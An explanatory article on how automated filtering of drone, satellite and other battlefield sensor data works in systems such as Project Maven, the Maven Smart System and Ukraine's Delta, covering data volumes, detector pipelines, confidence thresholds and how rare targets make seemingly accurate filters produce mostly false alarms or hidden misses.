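# Automated filtering of battlefield sensor data and how it can mislead intelligence analysts

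## Why there is more sensor data than people can examine

Automated filtering of battlefield sensor data is the use of software to select which data from military sensors reach a human analyst, and in what order. Armed forces adopted filters because their drones, satellites and listening stations recorded far more than their analysts could watch or read. Filters can also mislead analysts by leaving out an important vehicle or ranking a farm tractor at the top of the list.

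Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military term for collecting information about an adversary or an area with sensors and people. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*, a 2012 report by the US research institute RAND, divides the work that follows collection into processing, which turns raw data into a usable form; exploitation, which is the analysis itself; and dissemination, which delivers the results to those who need them. There are not enough people to do all the exploitation.

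### What the sensors record

Video has put the most pressure on analysts. The Predator and the Reaper were the US Air Force's large remotely piloted drones when RAND wrote. Their standard camera films in colour or infrared at 30 frames a second, with a field of view so narrow that it is nicknamed the "soda straw". Wide-area cameras cover more ground at a lower frame rate. Gorgon Stare, the first the Air Force deployed, covers several square kilometres at two frames a second. Its successor, ARGUS, has a 1.8-gigapixel camera that could cover more than 100 square kilometres.

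Besides photographs, satellites send down radar, thermal and radio data, as Defense One's *A boom in space-based intelligence is coming. Can ground networks keep up?* (2024) notes. A radar emits its own pulses and measures the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Signal interception records other people's transmissions, sometimes including the words but often only the time, frequency and direction. Unattended ground sensors are small devices that soldiers leave beside a road or drop from aircraft, as the United States did in the Vietnam-era network Igloo White. They register vibration, sound, heat or magnetic disturbance when something passes. An acoustic network is a set of microphones spread over an area. It locates a gun or tracks a drone using the small differences in when a sound reaches each microphone.

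Each type of sensor leaves some questions unanswered, so armies combine them. A vibration sensor can register that a heavy vehicle passed, but not whether it was a tank or a gravel lorry. A video camera can show which it was, but only if someone has pointed it at the road. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases* (Marlin, 2018) lists seven intelligence disciplines that a US Army analyst draws on, plus four supporting ones, which include captured documents and biometric records.

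As sensors became smaller and cheaper, the number of data streams grew. When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, the US Air Force had a handful of aircraft there that could deliver video. According to RAND, it later had hundreds, and US forces were collecting more than 10,000 hours of video a month. Ukraine has collected far more, mostly with much smaller drones. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, gathers video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews. Its founder said it had collected 2 million hours since 2022, which works out to at least 55,000 hours a month.

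Satellites have also added to the volume of data. Planet Labs, a company that flies small satellites, was taking 1.5 million pictures a day with 150 of them, according to Federal News Network. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, added more than 200 in two years, according to *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* (Edwards, 2026).

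### How much there is

The best recent official figures come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and makes maps for the US government. Its director at the time, Whitworth (2025), said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the agency stored more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and had delivered over 325 million unclassified images to government users in 2024. He also said that it receives millions of automated detections a day. This figure is more informative because detections are what remains after software has processed the images. Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* (2025) puts the agency's whole staff at about 9,000. Even one million detections a day would be more than a hundred for every employee, including those who are not analysts.

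Whitworth expected the volume of data from space to rise steeply over the following eight years. Pierson, who used to run analysis at the agency and wants it to automate faster, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year.

For Ukraine the figures are newer but harder to read. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, gives the video archive that Kyiv opened to its allies in March 2026 as more than two million hours, growing by over five terabytes a day. That total is the one OCHI gave in December 2024, so it is probably stale, and the real archive is probably a good deal larger. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* says that its recognition software goes through more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry also offers developers 5 million annotated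 frames for training such software. At 30 frames a second, that many frames would make about 46 hours of continuous film. (Annotators normally take scattered frames rather than whole clips, so the set covers many more scenes than this suggests.)

### How many analysts it would take

The most quoted figure on the shortage of analysts comes from Maxar Technologies, a commercial satellite company. Its chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that rate, a year of imagery would take about 31,000 analyst-years to review (85 × 365). Keeping up with this one company would therefore have required about 31,000 full-time analysts, more than three times the workforce of the National Geospatial-Intelligence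 Agency (NGA).

Relying heavily on that number would be unwise, because a company that sells imagery has no reason to understate how much of it there is, and "review" can mean anything from a glance to a written account of everything in the frame.

Such estimates are imprecise, and the NGA's own differ. Robert Cardillo, a former director, said that examining the commercial imagery expected over the next 20 years by hand would take eight million analysts (*Remarks as prepared for Robert Cardillo*), while Federal News Network reports six million from another NGA calculation.

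The number of analysts needed can be calculated more reliably for video, because an hour of it takes an hour to watch. A patrol that films around the clock produces 168 hours of video a week, or 21 eight-hour shifts. If each analyst works five shifts a week, one screen needs 21 ÷ 5 = 4.2 people, before allowing for leave and illness. AIwire (2017) reported that the general who oversaw the Pentagon's first video algorithms told an industry event that analysts stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time. At five shifts a week, one screen would need 5.6 people working 6-hour shifts or 3.1 working 11-hour shifts.

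By RAND's count, each round-the-clock Predator or Reaper patrol required up to 30 video analysts, including cover for leave and illness, though crews at the same site could share some staff. At the time, the Air Force had fewer than 60 camera views from these patrols. RAND projected that wide-area cameras could raise the number of views to nearly 4,000 by 2015.

| Staffing rule | One view | 60 views | 4,000 views |
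|---|---|---|---|
| One person watching at all times (4.2 analysts) | 4.2 | 252 | 16,800 |
| RAND's maximum video crew (30 analysts) | 30 | 1,800 | 120,000 |

The Air Force estimated that about 4,750 people did all the processing, exploitation and dissemination for its drones in 2011. Even the smallest staff that could watch 4,000 views would have been more than three times as large.

Watching the Ukrainian archive would take fewer people. At 2,000 working hours a year, its two million hours amount to 1,000 analyst-years, or about 330 people working throughout the three years of collection. An army could find that many, but they would have time to watch each recording only once, at normal speed, with none left to write anything down or compare it with other sources. Much of what they found would be too old to act on.

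The Pentagon has not hired enough analysts to keep up with the data. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said in Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* that it could not afford even 1,000 more under the budgets of the day. In *Drowning In Data*, Martin (2026), a former Army intelligence analyst, writes that the Pentagon now fills the gap with contractors, who take their knowledge with them when their contracts end.

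### What happened before automation

Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team working 24 hours a day could analyze only a fraction of one drone's data, and that most sensor data disappeared unseen. A CSIS account that Allen co-wrote adds that some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley acknowledged the problem in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act*, saying it made no sense to keep buying collection systems if the capacity to process their data did not keep pace.

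Analysts' time was also badly used. They counted cars and people on a screen, typed the totals into a spreadsheet, and carried printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to bring AI to this work, has said that 97 percent of the time was spent assembling the data and 3 percent analysing them. His figures are a recollection rather than a measurement, but the complaint is common. Lopez reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that the NGA's director of analysis estimated her staff might spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in places everyone was already watching.

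Unwatched footage did have some value. Allen writes that after a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where they had come from. But they knew where to look only after the bomb had done its harm.

The value of a filter depends on what would happen to the data without it. Suppose that software finds seven of ten enemy vehicles in recordings that no one would have opened. The army learns of seven vehicles it would otherwise have missed, and it is no worse off for missing the other three. If the same software replaces analysts who were watching one feed closely, they might have found those three. Both situations occur, so a claim that filtering helps or harms means little unless it is clear which one it describes.

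The available claims that the software helps come from the organisations that run it. Whitworth said that computer vision had helped analysts get through 40 percent more imagery in a year (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*). Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI can save analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy. Neither figure measures the quality of the output, and 40 percent is small compared with the shortfalls above.

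Automation has not reached everyone either. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports an NGA official saying in June 2026 that an analyst there starts by running computer vision, which helps show which images to open. But Pierson, whose information runs to January 2026, writes that US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people scanning by hand.

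### Detectors, alerts and misses

For example, a unit might fly a reconnaissance drone along a line of trees behind the front to look for truck-mounted rocket launchers. A detector, which is a model trained to mark given categories of objects or patterns in sensor data, processes the drone's video. It draws a box around anything that resembles a launcher and assigns a confidence score, in this case between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the detection is right eight times in ten, and Pierson notes that there is little doctrine on how analysts should handle such scores. The unit has set a threshold of 0.6, so detections that score lower do not appear on the screen.

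The drone passes a launcher parked in the open. The launcher scores 0.91, and the analyst gets an alert, which is a detection that the filter puts before a person. Further on, the drone passes a tractor with a long crop sprayer folded over its back. The tractor scores 0.68 and raises a false alarm, which is an alert for something the filter has misidentified. A second launcher sits under netting with only its cab showing. It scores 0.41 and becomes a miss, which is a relevant item for which the filter raises no alert. The footage of the second launcher joins the discarded data, which is everything the filter does not put before a person, whether someone deletes it, the drone never transmits it, or it sits unseen in storage.

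A filter's false alarms are easier to discover than the launchers it misses. If the filter flags a tractor as a launcher, an analyst can look at the image and dismiss it, which takes a few seconds, and the unit can count such mistakes at the end of the week. An analyst in a hurry may accept the tractor as a launcher, but someone else can still check the image. If the filter misses a real launcher, no analyst receives an image to check. The unit will learn of the launcher only if another sensor picks it up, someone goes back through the recording, or it fires.

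Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would have let the launcher through, along with every lorry and haystack that scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The number of these false alarms depends largely on how rare launchers are among everything the drone films.

The asymmetry also makes published success rates hard to interpret. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its software identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time. Calculating that figure requires knowing how much equipment the software missed, and the ministry does not explain how it found out. Whitworth told an audience, according to Via Satellite, that the responsibility of not missing something kept him awake, and a count of alerts cannot show whether anything was missed.

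Many more targets go unnoticed when nobody reviews the footage than when software filters it, but a commander who is told that nobody has watched a tree line knows that it may hide anything. If software has scanned the footage and raised no alerts, the commander can easily mistake that for a report that the tree line is empty.

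## The steps from raw signal to alert

A drone's video goes through about eight steps before an alert appears on an analyst's screen, and each step removes information. Some of this information stays on a disk, where an analyst could still find it, but the rest is permanently lost.

The best-documented example is Project Maven. Its first users asked for most of the steps that now follow the detector.

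### Project Maven's first detectors

Maven grew out of a visit to Baghdad in 2016 by Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's procurement chief. He saw video from small tactical drones, asked who was analysing it and learned that no one was, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. A working group in the Pentagon's intelligence office spent two months on the problem, then showed Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work how software could put dots on vehicles in a video and store them for later use.

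Work's Department of Defense memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, founded the team. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that its first task would be sorting video from surveillance drones. The Department of Defense said at the time that the team had picked 38 classes of objects for its detectors, mostly for the fight against Islamic State. The team wanted working software in soldiers' hands within six months. Allen writes that, to save time, it labelled images, built the computing infrastructure, developed the algorithms and collected users' feedback all at once.

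Naval special warfare teams at forward bases tried the software first and were unimpressed. It drew boxes around vehicles, buildings and people, but many of the boxes were wrong. The Modern War Institute puts the early accuracy at about 50 percent, and Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts it at about 80 percent, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Maven's users wanted each box the software drew around an object to have a position on a map, so that they could click on it and create a target record. They also wanted the software to follow an object once it had found one, and to warn them of activity just outside the area on their screens. The Maven team had assumed that it needed only the best algorithms, but it found that they worked badly inside the military's existing software and that it also needed a new interface.

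### One minute of video

Suppose the drone from the earlier example films its line of trees for one minute. It passes the rocket launcher in the open, the tractor with the folded sprayer, and the launcher under netting, and each stays in view for eight seconds. The figures below are illustrative rather than Maven's own, but they fit ordinary high-definition video and a common type of detector.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | What the step loses |
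|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the aircraft | Everything the sensors could observe | One camera view, 1,800 frames | Whatever lies outside the view |
| Compression and transmission | 11 gigabytes of raw frames | About 38 megabytes | Fine texture, and frames damaged by interference |
| Detection | 1,800 frames | Boxes with categories and scores | Objects that score too low or have no category |
| Removal of duplicate boxes | Several boxes per object | One box per object in each frame | Sometimes the second of two overlapping vehicles |
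| Tracking | 480 boxes | 2 tracks | Objects seen only for an instant |
| Matching with other sensors | 2 tracks, plus other reports | 2 entries on a map | The margin of error in the position |
| Ranking | Entries from every feed | An ordered list | In practice, the bottom of the list |
| Display | The top of the list | A labelled box | Rejected boxes and rival categories |

**On the aircraft.** A crew member points the camera, sets the zoom and chooses between colour and infrared. These manual choices often exclude more information than any later step. With a narrow field of view, a vehicle 200 metres to one side may never enter the video. The aircraft also records its own position and the camera's angle, without which nobody can later work out where on the ground an object was.

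A raw high-definition frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at three bytes each, or about 6.2 megabytes. At 30 frames a second, one minute of video takes up 11.2 gigabytes. A radio link that carries 5 megabits a second can move only 37.5 megabytes in a minute, so the drone has to shrink the video by a factor of about 300. Compression software sends a complete frame every so often and describes the frames in between as changes to it. Within each frame, it keeps the broad patterns of light and dark and throws away fine detail.

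Engineers designed these video compression methods for human viewers, who hardly notice the missing detail, but a detector may depend on it. The mesh of a camouflage net and the thin edges of launch tubes are among the first details lost. Interference does further damage because an error in one frame carries over into the frames built on it. If video runs at 30 frames per second with a complete frame every two seconds, one burst of jamming can spoil up to 60 frames.

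Many detectors first shrink the picture again, for instance to fit a square of 640 × 640 pixels. A launcher seven metres long, filmed at 10 centimetres per pixel, is 70 pixels long in the original and about 23 after shrinking. If the crew zooms out to 50 centimetres per pixel, the launcher is 14 pixels long in the original and less than 5 after shrinking. The software can avoid this shrinking by cutting the frame into six overlapping tiles and processing each at full size, but that takes about six times as much computing.

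The detector is a neural network, a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers. Its early layers pick out edges, and later layers combine them into textures and shapes. In a common design, the last layer covers the picture with three grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, using the finest for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. The network calculates a candidate box for each of the 8,400 cells. Each candidate has four numbers for the box's position and size, plus a raw score for each category. With Maven's original 38 categories, that would be 42 numbers per candidate.

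In one minute the network produces 8,400 × 1,800, or about 15 million, candidate boxes, nearly all of them around nothing. A formula turns the raw score *z* into a confidence score *s* between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The formula converts the raw score for the launcher in the open from 2.3 to 0.91, the tractor's from 0.75 to 0.68, and the netted launcher's from −0.36 to 0.41. It only maps the scores to a range between 0 and 1, so it cannot turn them into reliable probabilities.

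The raw scores depend on training. People draw boxes on thousands of frames and name what is in them. Software then gradually adjusts the network's numbers so that the raw score for the right category rises at the marked places and falls everywhere else. A high score therefore means that something resembles what the annotators marked. An object in a category that nobody labelled has no score of its own, however clearly it appears in the picture. Labelling was slow in Maven's early days, when annotators went through drone video frame by frame to teach the algorithms to follow vehicles across deserts, according to SpaceNews. Contractors did the labelling for years, but the NGA has begun moving it to its own analysts, who are to label images as part of their normal work.

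A detection may have to pass more than one threshold. The developers usually build a low cut-off into the detector, perhaps 0.25, to remove the millions of empty boxes. The platform that shows the detections can apply a higher one, and some interfaces let the analyst move it with a slider. If the developers had set their cut-off at 0.5, an analyst who lowered the slider to 0.4 would still not see the netted launcher, because the detector would already have discarded its box.

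CSIS's explainer on the Maven Smart System is detailed in most respects but doesn't identify who chooses these thresholds. That is hard to pin down because the work is spread across organisations. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes sending computer-vision detections to several other platforms, so the people who tune a model may never meet the analysts who depend on it. A threshold that suits a headquarters looking for anything unusual may also be useless to a unit with two analysts and an hour to spare.

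**Removing duplicates.** Neighbouring cells often produce boxes for the same object. The usual remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any box of the same category that overlaps it too much. It then repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical limit is 0.5.

The rule can delete a real vehicle. If two launchers stand side by side and the drone films them from a low angle, one partly hides the other. Say that each box is 60 pixels wide and 30 high, and the second sits 15 pixels to the right of the first. They share 45 × 30 = 1,350 pixels and together cover 2,250, so the overlap is 0.6. The software deletes the lower-scoring box, and the analyst sees one launcher. (Some newer detectors learn to produce a single box per object and skip this step, but they can confuse crowded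 vehicles too.)

**From boxes to tracks.** Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames. It uses an object's previous position and speed to predict its position in the next frame, then assigns it the new box closest to that prediction. The open launcher and the tractor each appear in 240 frames, so the software links 480 boxes into two tracks.

The tracker may start a track only after three detections in a row. This filters out flickering errors, but also a real vehicle that is visible for only two frames between trees. A lorry that disappears behind a barn for several seconds may get a new number when it reappears and be counted twice. Tracking can also make up for weak detections, because some trackers use boxes below the threshold to continue an existing track. If the drone had filmed the second launcher driving across open ground and then under its netting, the boxes at 0.41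 might have continued its track. But the launcher was parked there before the drone arrived, so there was no track to continue.

To place a track on a map, the software needs the aircraft's position, the camera's angle and the height of the terrain. Maven's first version could not do this reliably. Trajectory Magazine reports that the team paired the detector with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates a detected object's coordinates.

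A small error in the camera's recorded angle can put a launcher on the wrong side of a farmyard wall. Suppose the drone flies 3,000 metres above the ground with its camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizon. The launcher is then 6,000 metres away in a straight line. If the recorded angle is off by a tenth of a degree, the line of sight moves by about 10 metres at that distance. Because the line meets the ground at a slant, the position on the map moves by about 21 metres.

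The software can then compare the track with reports from other sensors and link those that agree in place and time, within their margins of error. An intercepted radio signal near the trees might strengthen the case for a launcher, or it might come from something else. In 2024 the Maven Smart System at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number had since grown considerably. If the map shows the launcher as a single point, the analyst can't see the 21 metres of uncertainty.

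The software ranks the entries from all feeds before displaying them to the analyst. A simple ranking multiplies each entry's confidence score by a weight for its category. If launchers have a weight of 10 and ordinary lorries a weight of 2, a real launcher with a confidence score of 0.91 gets 9.1 points, and a tractor mislabelled as a launcher with a score of 0.68 gets 6.8. A lorry with a score of 0.95 gets only 1.9. The tractor therefore ranks far above the lorry, even if the lorry is carrying the launcher's ammunition. An analyst who has time for only 50 of 400 entries will not see the other 350, although all of them passed the threshold.

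The NGA writes that Maven directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. This implies some ordering of that activity, but the NGA does not describe the rule. The ranking that CSIS describes comes later, after a user has selected a target, when the platform compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.

The analyst finally sees a labeled yellow box on an image. CSIS notes that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, and that the platform makes this quick. If the detector has mislabeled a tractor as a launcher, a label without scores makes the error harder to catch because the analyst can't see how close the decision was. The detector may have scored the object 0.68 as a launcher and 0.65 as a farm vehicle, and an analyst who saw both numbers would probably zoom in before confirming the label.

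### What can be recovered

Filtering is reversible if the raw data survive and someone can find the low-ranked items. In the example, the netted launcher is still in the 37.5 megabytes of video that reached the ground. A suspicious analyst could lower the threshold or replay that minute of video. Next year the unit could run a better detector over the recording, even one for a category that did not exist when the drone flew.

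Storing video at this quality is cheap. One stream running around the clock fills about 54 gigabytes a day, or 20 terabytes a year. But storing it doesn't restore what compression removed, and a recording helps only if someone has a reason to open it before the retention period ends.

Filtering is irreversible when the sensor sends only its detections, or small pictures cut out around them, and then erases the rest. Sensors usually do this because the link is too slow to send everything. At 100 kilobits a second, the minute of compressed video would take 50 minutes to send, while two cut-outs of 20 kilobytes each would take about three seconds. If the detector runs on the drone with a threshold of 0.6, the drone sends only the cut-outs of the real launcher and the tractor. Once it overwrites its memory, changing the threshold cannot recover the second launcher.

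For many sensors, sending only cut-outs is still the better choice. A drone under heavy jamming may get only a few seconds of usable connection, and a ground sensor that has to run for months on a battery cannot transmit all day. Short transmissions are also harder for an enemy to locate. Two cut-outs that arrive in time are more useful than a full recording that arrives after the launcher has fired and left, or never arrives.

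Wide-area cameras were capturing more imagery than they could transmit years before neural networks became common. ARGUS, a 1.8-gigapixel camera, could not send its whole picture to the ground. DARPA, the US defence research agency, planned instead for it to send at least 65 video windows of 640 × 480 pixels, which users could place where they liked or lock onto a moving vehicle. Sixty-five windows contain about 20 million pixels, or 1.1 percent of the full picture. Gorgon Stare likewise sent selected views in flight and stored the wider imagery on board for download after landing. Analysts could therefore see what had not been sent, but only hours later and only if the aircraft returned.

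The clearest example of filtering in space is a small civilian satellite, Φ-sat-1, which the European Space Agency launched in 2020 with a neural network to identify images too cloudy to be worth sending. Cloud suits on-board filtering because it is common, easy to recognise and of no interest to most users. Rocket launchers are rare and their crews try to hide them, so a low error rate on clouds is weak evidence that a satellite could safely discard images in which it detects no launcher.

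The US military is moving in the same direction. The NGA plans to supply computer-vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who wants computing power in containers close to the troops. Neither account specifies how long such systems would keep their raw data. A drone can store a few hours of video in a loop and let operators on the ground request any part of it, which would leave at least some time to recover something the filter missed.

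### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Google, an early partner, supplied the Pentagon with its open-source machine-learning library, which the project used for computer vision. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from different sources, took over shortly afterwards and has remained the main contractor.

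Work on drone video continued after the change of supplier. In its budget for the 2020 fiscal year, the Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* gave Maven's purpose as augmenting and automating the exploitation of drone video, and put the cost at $221.2 million. But the most visible product of the following years was a platform that addressed users' early complaints about maps, tracking and software that did not fit together. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with a group of technology companies through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

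CSIS distinguishes Maven, the whole programme including the detectors, from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that shows Maven's detections and many other feeds on one map. News reports often confuse the two. The platform can also show detections from outside suppliers' models, and it now includes language models that answer questions about the data. An error on its screen may therefore come from an NGA detector, an outside supplier's detector or the software that merged the detections, and the yellow box may not show which.

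Responsibility for Maven has also moved between offices. The project started in the Pentagon's intelligence office. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the NGA, which took the computer-vision work, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform to move to the AI office. He also told officials to make the platform a program of record, meaning an approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Harper, writing eight days before that deadline, reported the order but did not report that it had been carried out.

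The number of users has grown quickly. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field of operations. A year later the platform had more than 20,000 users. A Pentagon official told Harper's audience that the figure was about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. On 1 October a new licence opened the platform to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Before that, only specified Marine units could use it, and only on one secret network.

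In 2017, Maven engineers worked beside the special operations teams using the system, who could complain about a bad detection box the same day. Most of the users added during this growth have no such contact. The platform has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Analysts lose less time moving between terminals, but they also have fewer separate systems in which to notice something Maven has missed.

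NATO also bought the platform for its main military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully ready, technically and operationally, in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, partly because they worry about depending on an American company. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for a version named Saturn, which will serve every branch of its armed forces.

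*Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, explains that NATO's declaration meant it had accredited the platform for use on its secret network, but had not necessarily connected every data feed or trained the staff at each site. The article also likens the platform to Delta, Ukraine's own system, and says they differ mainly in scale.

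### Ukraine's systems

Delta is a shared digital map that shows Ukrainian units enemy positions, using information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and people. It corresponds roughly to the Maven Smart System. Avengers, the defence ministry's recognition software, is the counterpart of Maven's detectors. It marks vehicles and other equipment in the video that units stream through Delta.

The steps in Ukraine are much the same as in Maven, but Maven's first task was footage that nobody was watching. Most Ukrainian reconnaissance video comes from small drones whose crews watch it live, so the detector often rechecks what a person has already seen. It then matters less if the software misses something, unless the crew begins to rely on it. Headquarters that follow many streams at once are closer to the American situation, since nobody there can watch them all.

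Some Ukrainian attack drones also carry recognition software that keeps them on course for a target after jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot usually picks the target first. This software processes data on board but does not filter it for an analyst.

Ukraine also keeps much of its footage. Analysts and developers can search the recordings in the OCHI archive again with newer detectors, and they may find a launcher that everyone missed in 2024. The launcher will have moved by then, but its image can help train the next detector.

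## Why rare targets make accurate filters unreliable

A detector that classifies 99 of every 100 images correctly can still be wrong in 98 of every 100 alerts if the objects it looks for are rare. Rocket launchers, for example, are rare among the fields, roofs and lorries that a drone or satellite films.

### Recall, precision and base rate

Recall is the share of relevant items that trigger an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are relevant, and the false alarm rate is the share of irrelevant items that trigger an alert. Calculating precision requires recall, the base rate and the false alarm rate.

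Suppose software cuts a batch of satellite images into 1,000,000 tiles, of which 200 show a launcher, for a base rate of 0.02 percent. The filter has a recall of 90 percent and raises false alarms on 1 percent of the tiles without a launcher.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No launcher | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |
| Total | 10,178 | 989,822 | 1,000,000 |

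Only 180 of the 10,178 alerts are correct, so precision is about 1.8 percent. The filter rarely flags an empty tile, but there are 4,999 empty tiles for every launcher.

Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting tiles. It states that the probability of a launcher, given an alert, is

P(launcher | alert) = P(alert | launcher) × P(launcher) / P(alert)

The left side is the precision. On the right, P(alert | launcher) is the recall *r*, and P(launcher) is the base rate *b*. An alert comes either from a launcher, with probability *r* × *b*, or from an empty tile, with probability *f* × (1 − *b*), where *f* is the false alarm rate. Therefore

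precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With the numbers above, this is 0.00018 / (0.00018 + 0.009998), or 1.8 percent again. To make half of the alerts correct at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.018 percent.

The problem is hard to see from the filter's accuracy in the everyday sense, which is the share of all tiles it sorts correctly. This filter is 99.0 percent accurate. A filter that never raised an alert would be 99.98 percent accurate, because it would be right about every empty tile.

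Precision measured in a test can also differ greatly from precision in the field. Developers need plenty of launchers to test on, so they may use a test set in which half the tiles contain one. The table shows a filter with fixed recall and false alarm rate at different base rates.

| Tiles that show a launcher | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.8% |

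A supplier could truthfully advertise 98.9 percent precision for the same filter that an army finds to be 1.8 percent precise. The false alarm rate is a better figure to ask for, but it is hard to interpret without the tile size. If each tile covers 100 by 100 metres, the million tiles cover 10,000 square kilometres, and a false alarm rate of 1 percent means about one false alarm per square kilometre. An analyst can more easily judge whether that density is tolerable.

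The filter is still useful despite its low precision. An analyst who opens alerts looks at about 57 tiles for each launcher, an 88-fold reduction from the 5,000 they would look at if they opened tiles at random.

### How staffing sets the threshold

Suppose the unit has two analysts for this batch and each check takes 30 seconds. Working one eight-hour shift each, they can check roughly 2,000 alerts, but the filter has raised 10,178. Someone raises the threshold, so recall falls to 60 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.15 percent.

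| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 180 | 120 |
| False alarms | 9,998 | about 1,500 |
| Misses | 20 | 80 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Time to check every alert | 85 hours | 13.5 hours |

The filter now seems better to the analysts because one alert in 14 is correct instead of one in 57, and they finish before the end of the shift. But it misses four times as many launchers as before. The unit could estimate the number of missed launchers by checking a random sample of discarded tiles, but the sample would have to be very large, because even now only about one discarded tile in 12,500 contains a launcher.

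With two analysts, raising the threshold was the right choice. If they had kept the low threshold and checked 2,000 of its alerts at random, they would have found about 35 launchers instead of 120. Checking the 2,000 alerts with the highest scores amounts to raising the threshold. The problem is that the threshold was chosen to fit the number of analysts, so nobody had to decide whether missing 60 more launchers was acceptable.

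A commander who saw both columns might have decided differently. Going back to the low threshold would find 60 more launchers but add about 8,500 false alarms, or about 142 per extra launcher. If each false alarm takes 30 seconds to check, that is 71 minutes of work for each extra launcher. By keeping the high threshold, the unit is acting as if finding a launcher were worth less than 71 minutes of an analyst's time. Few commanders would agree with that, although they might have no more analysts to assign.

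These calculations assume that analysts recognise every launcher in the data they check. That is optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they seldom see one. The calculations also ignore delay, even though an extra launcher found on the third day of checking may have left on the first day.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Decision theory offers a rule for setting the threshold on purpose. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that an item is relevant. Hiding the item has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and showing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The filter should show the item when hiding it would cost more, which is when

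*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a launcher is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should show anything with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance, or about 0.1 percent, of being a launcher. Most of what it shows will then be false alarms, and the unit should want it set that way. If the two errors are equally bad, the filter should show only items that are more likely than not to be launchers.

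The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the alert. It wastes 30 seconds if an analyst only looks at the image, but if a tired analyst mistakes a tractor for a target and passes it on to an artillery battery, the farmer may be killed. A threshold low enough for a first look is therefore far too low for a decision to fire, and a unit that uses the same threshold for both will set it wrong for at least one of them.

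Staff limits also change *F*. When there are more alerts than the analysts can check, 30 seconds spent on a tractor leaves less time for the next item in the queue, which might be a launcher. The unit does best by checking items in order of expected value, *p* × *M*, until time runs out. The cutoff then rises with the workload, so on a busy day analysts skip some tiles they would have opened on a quiet one.

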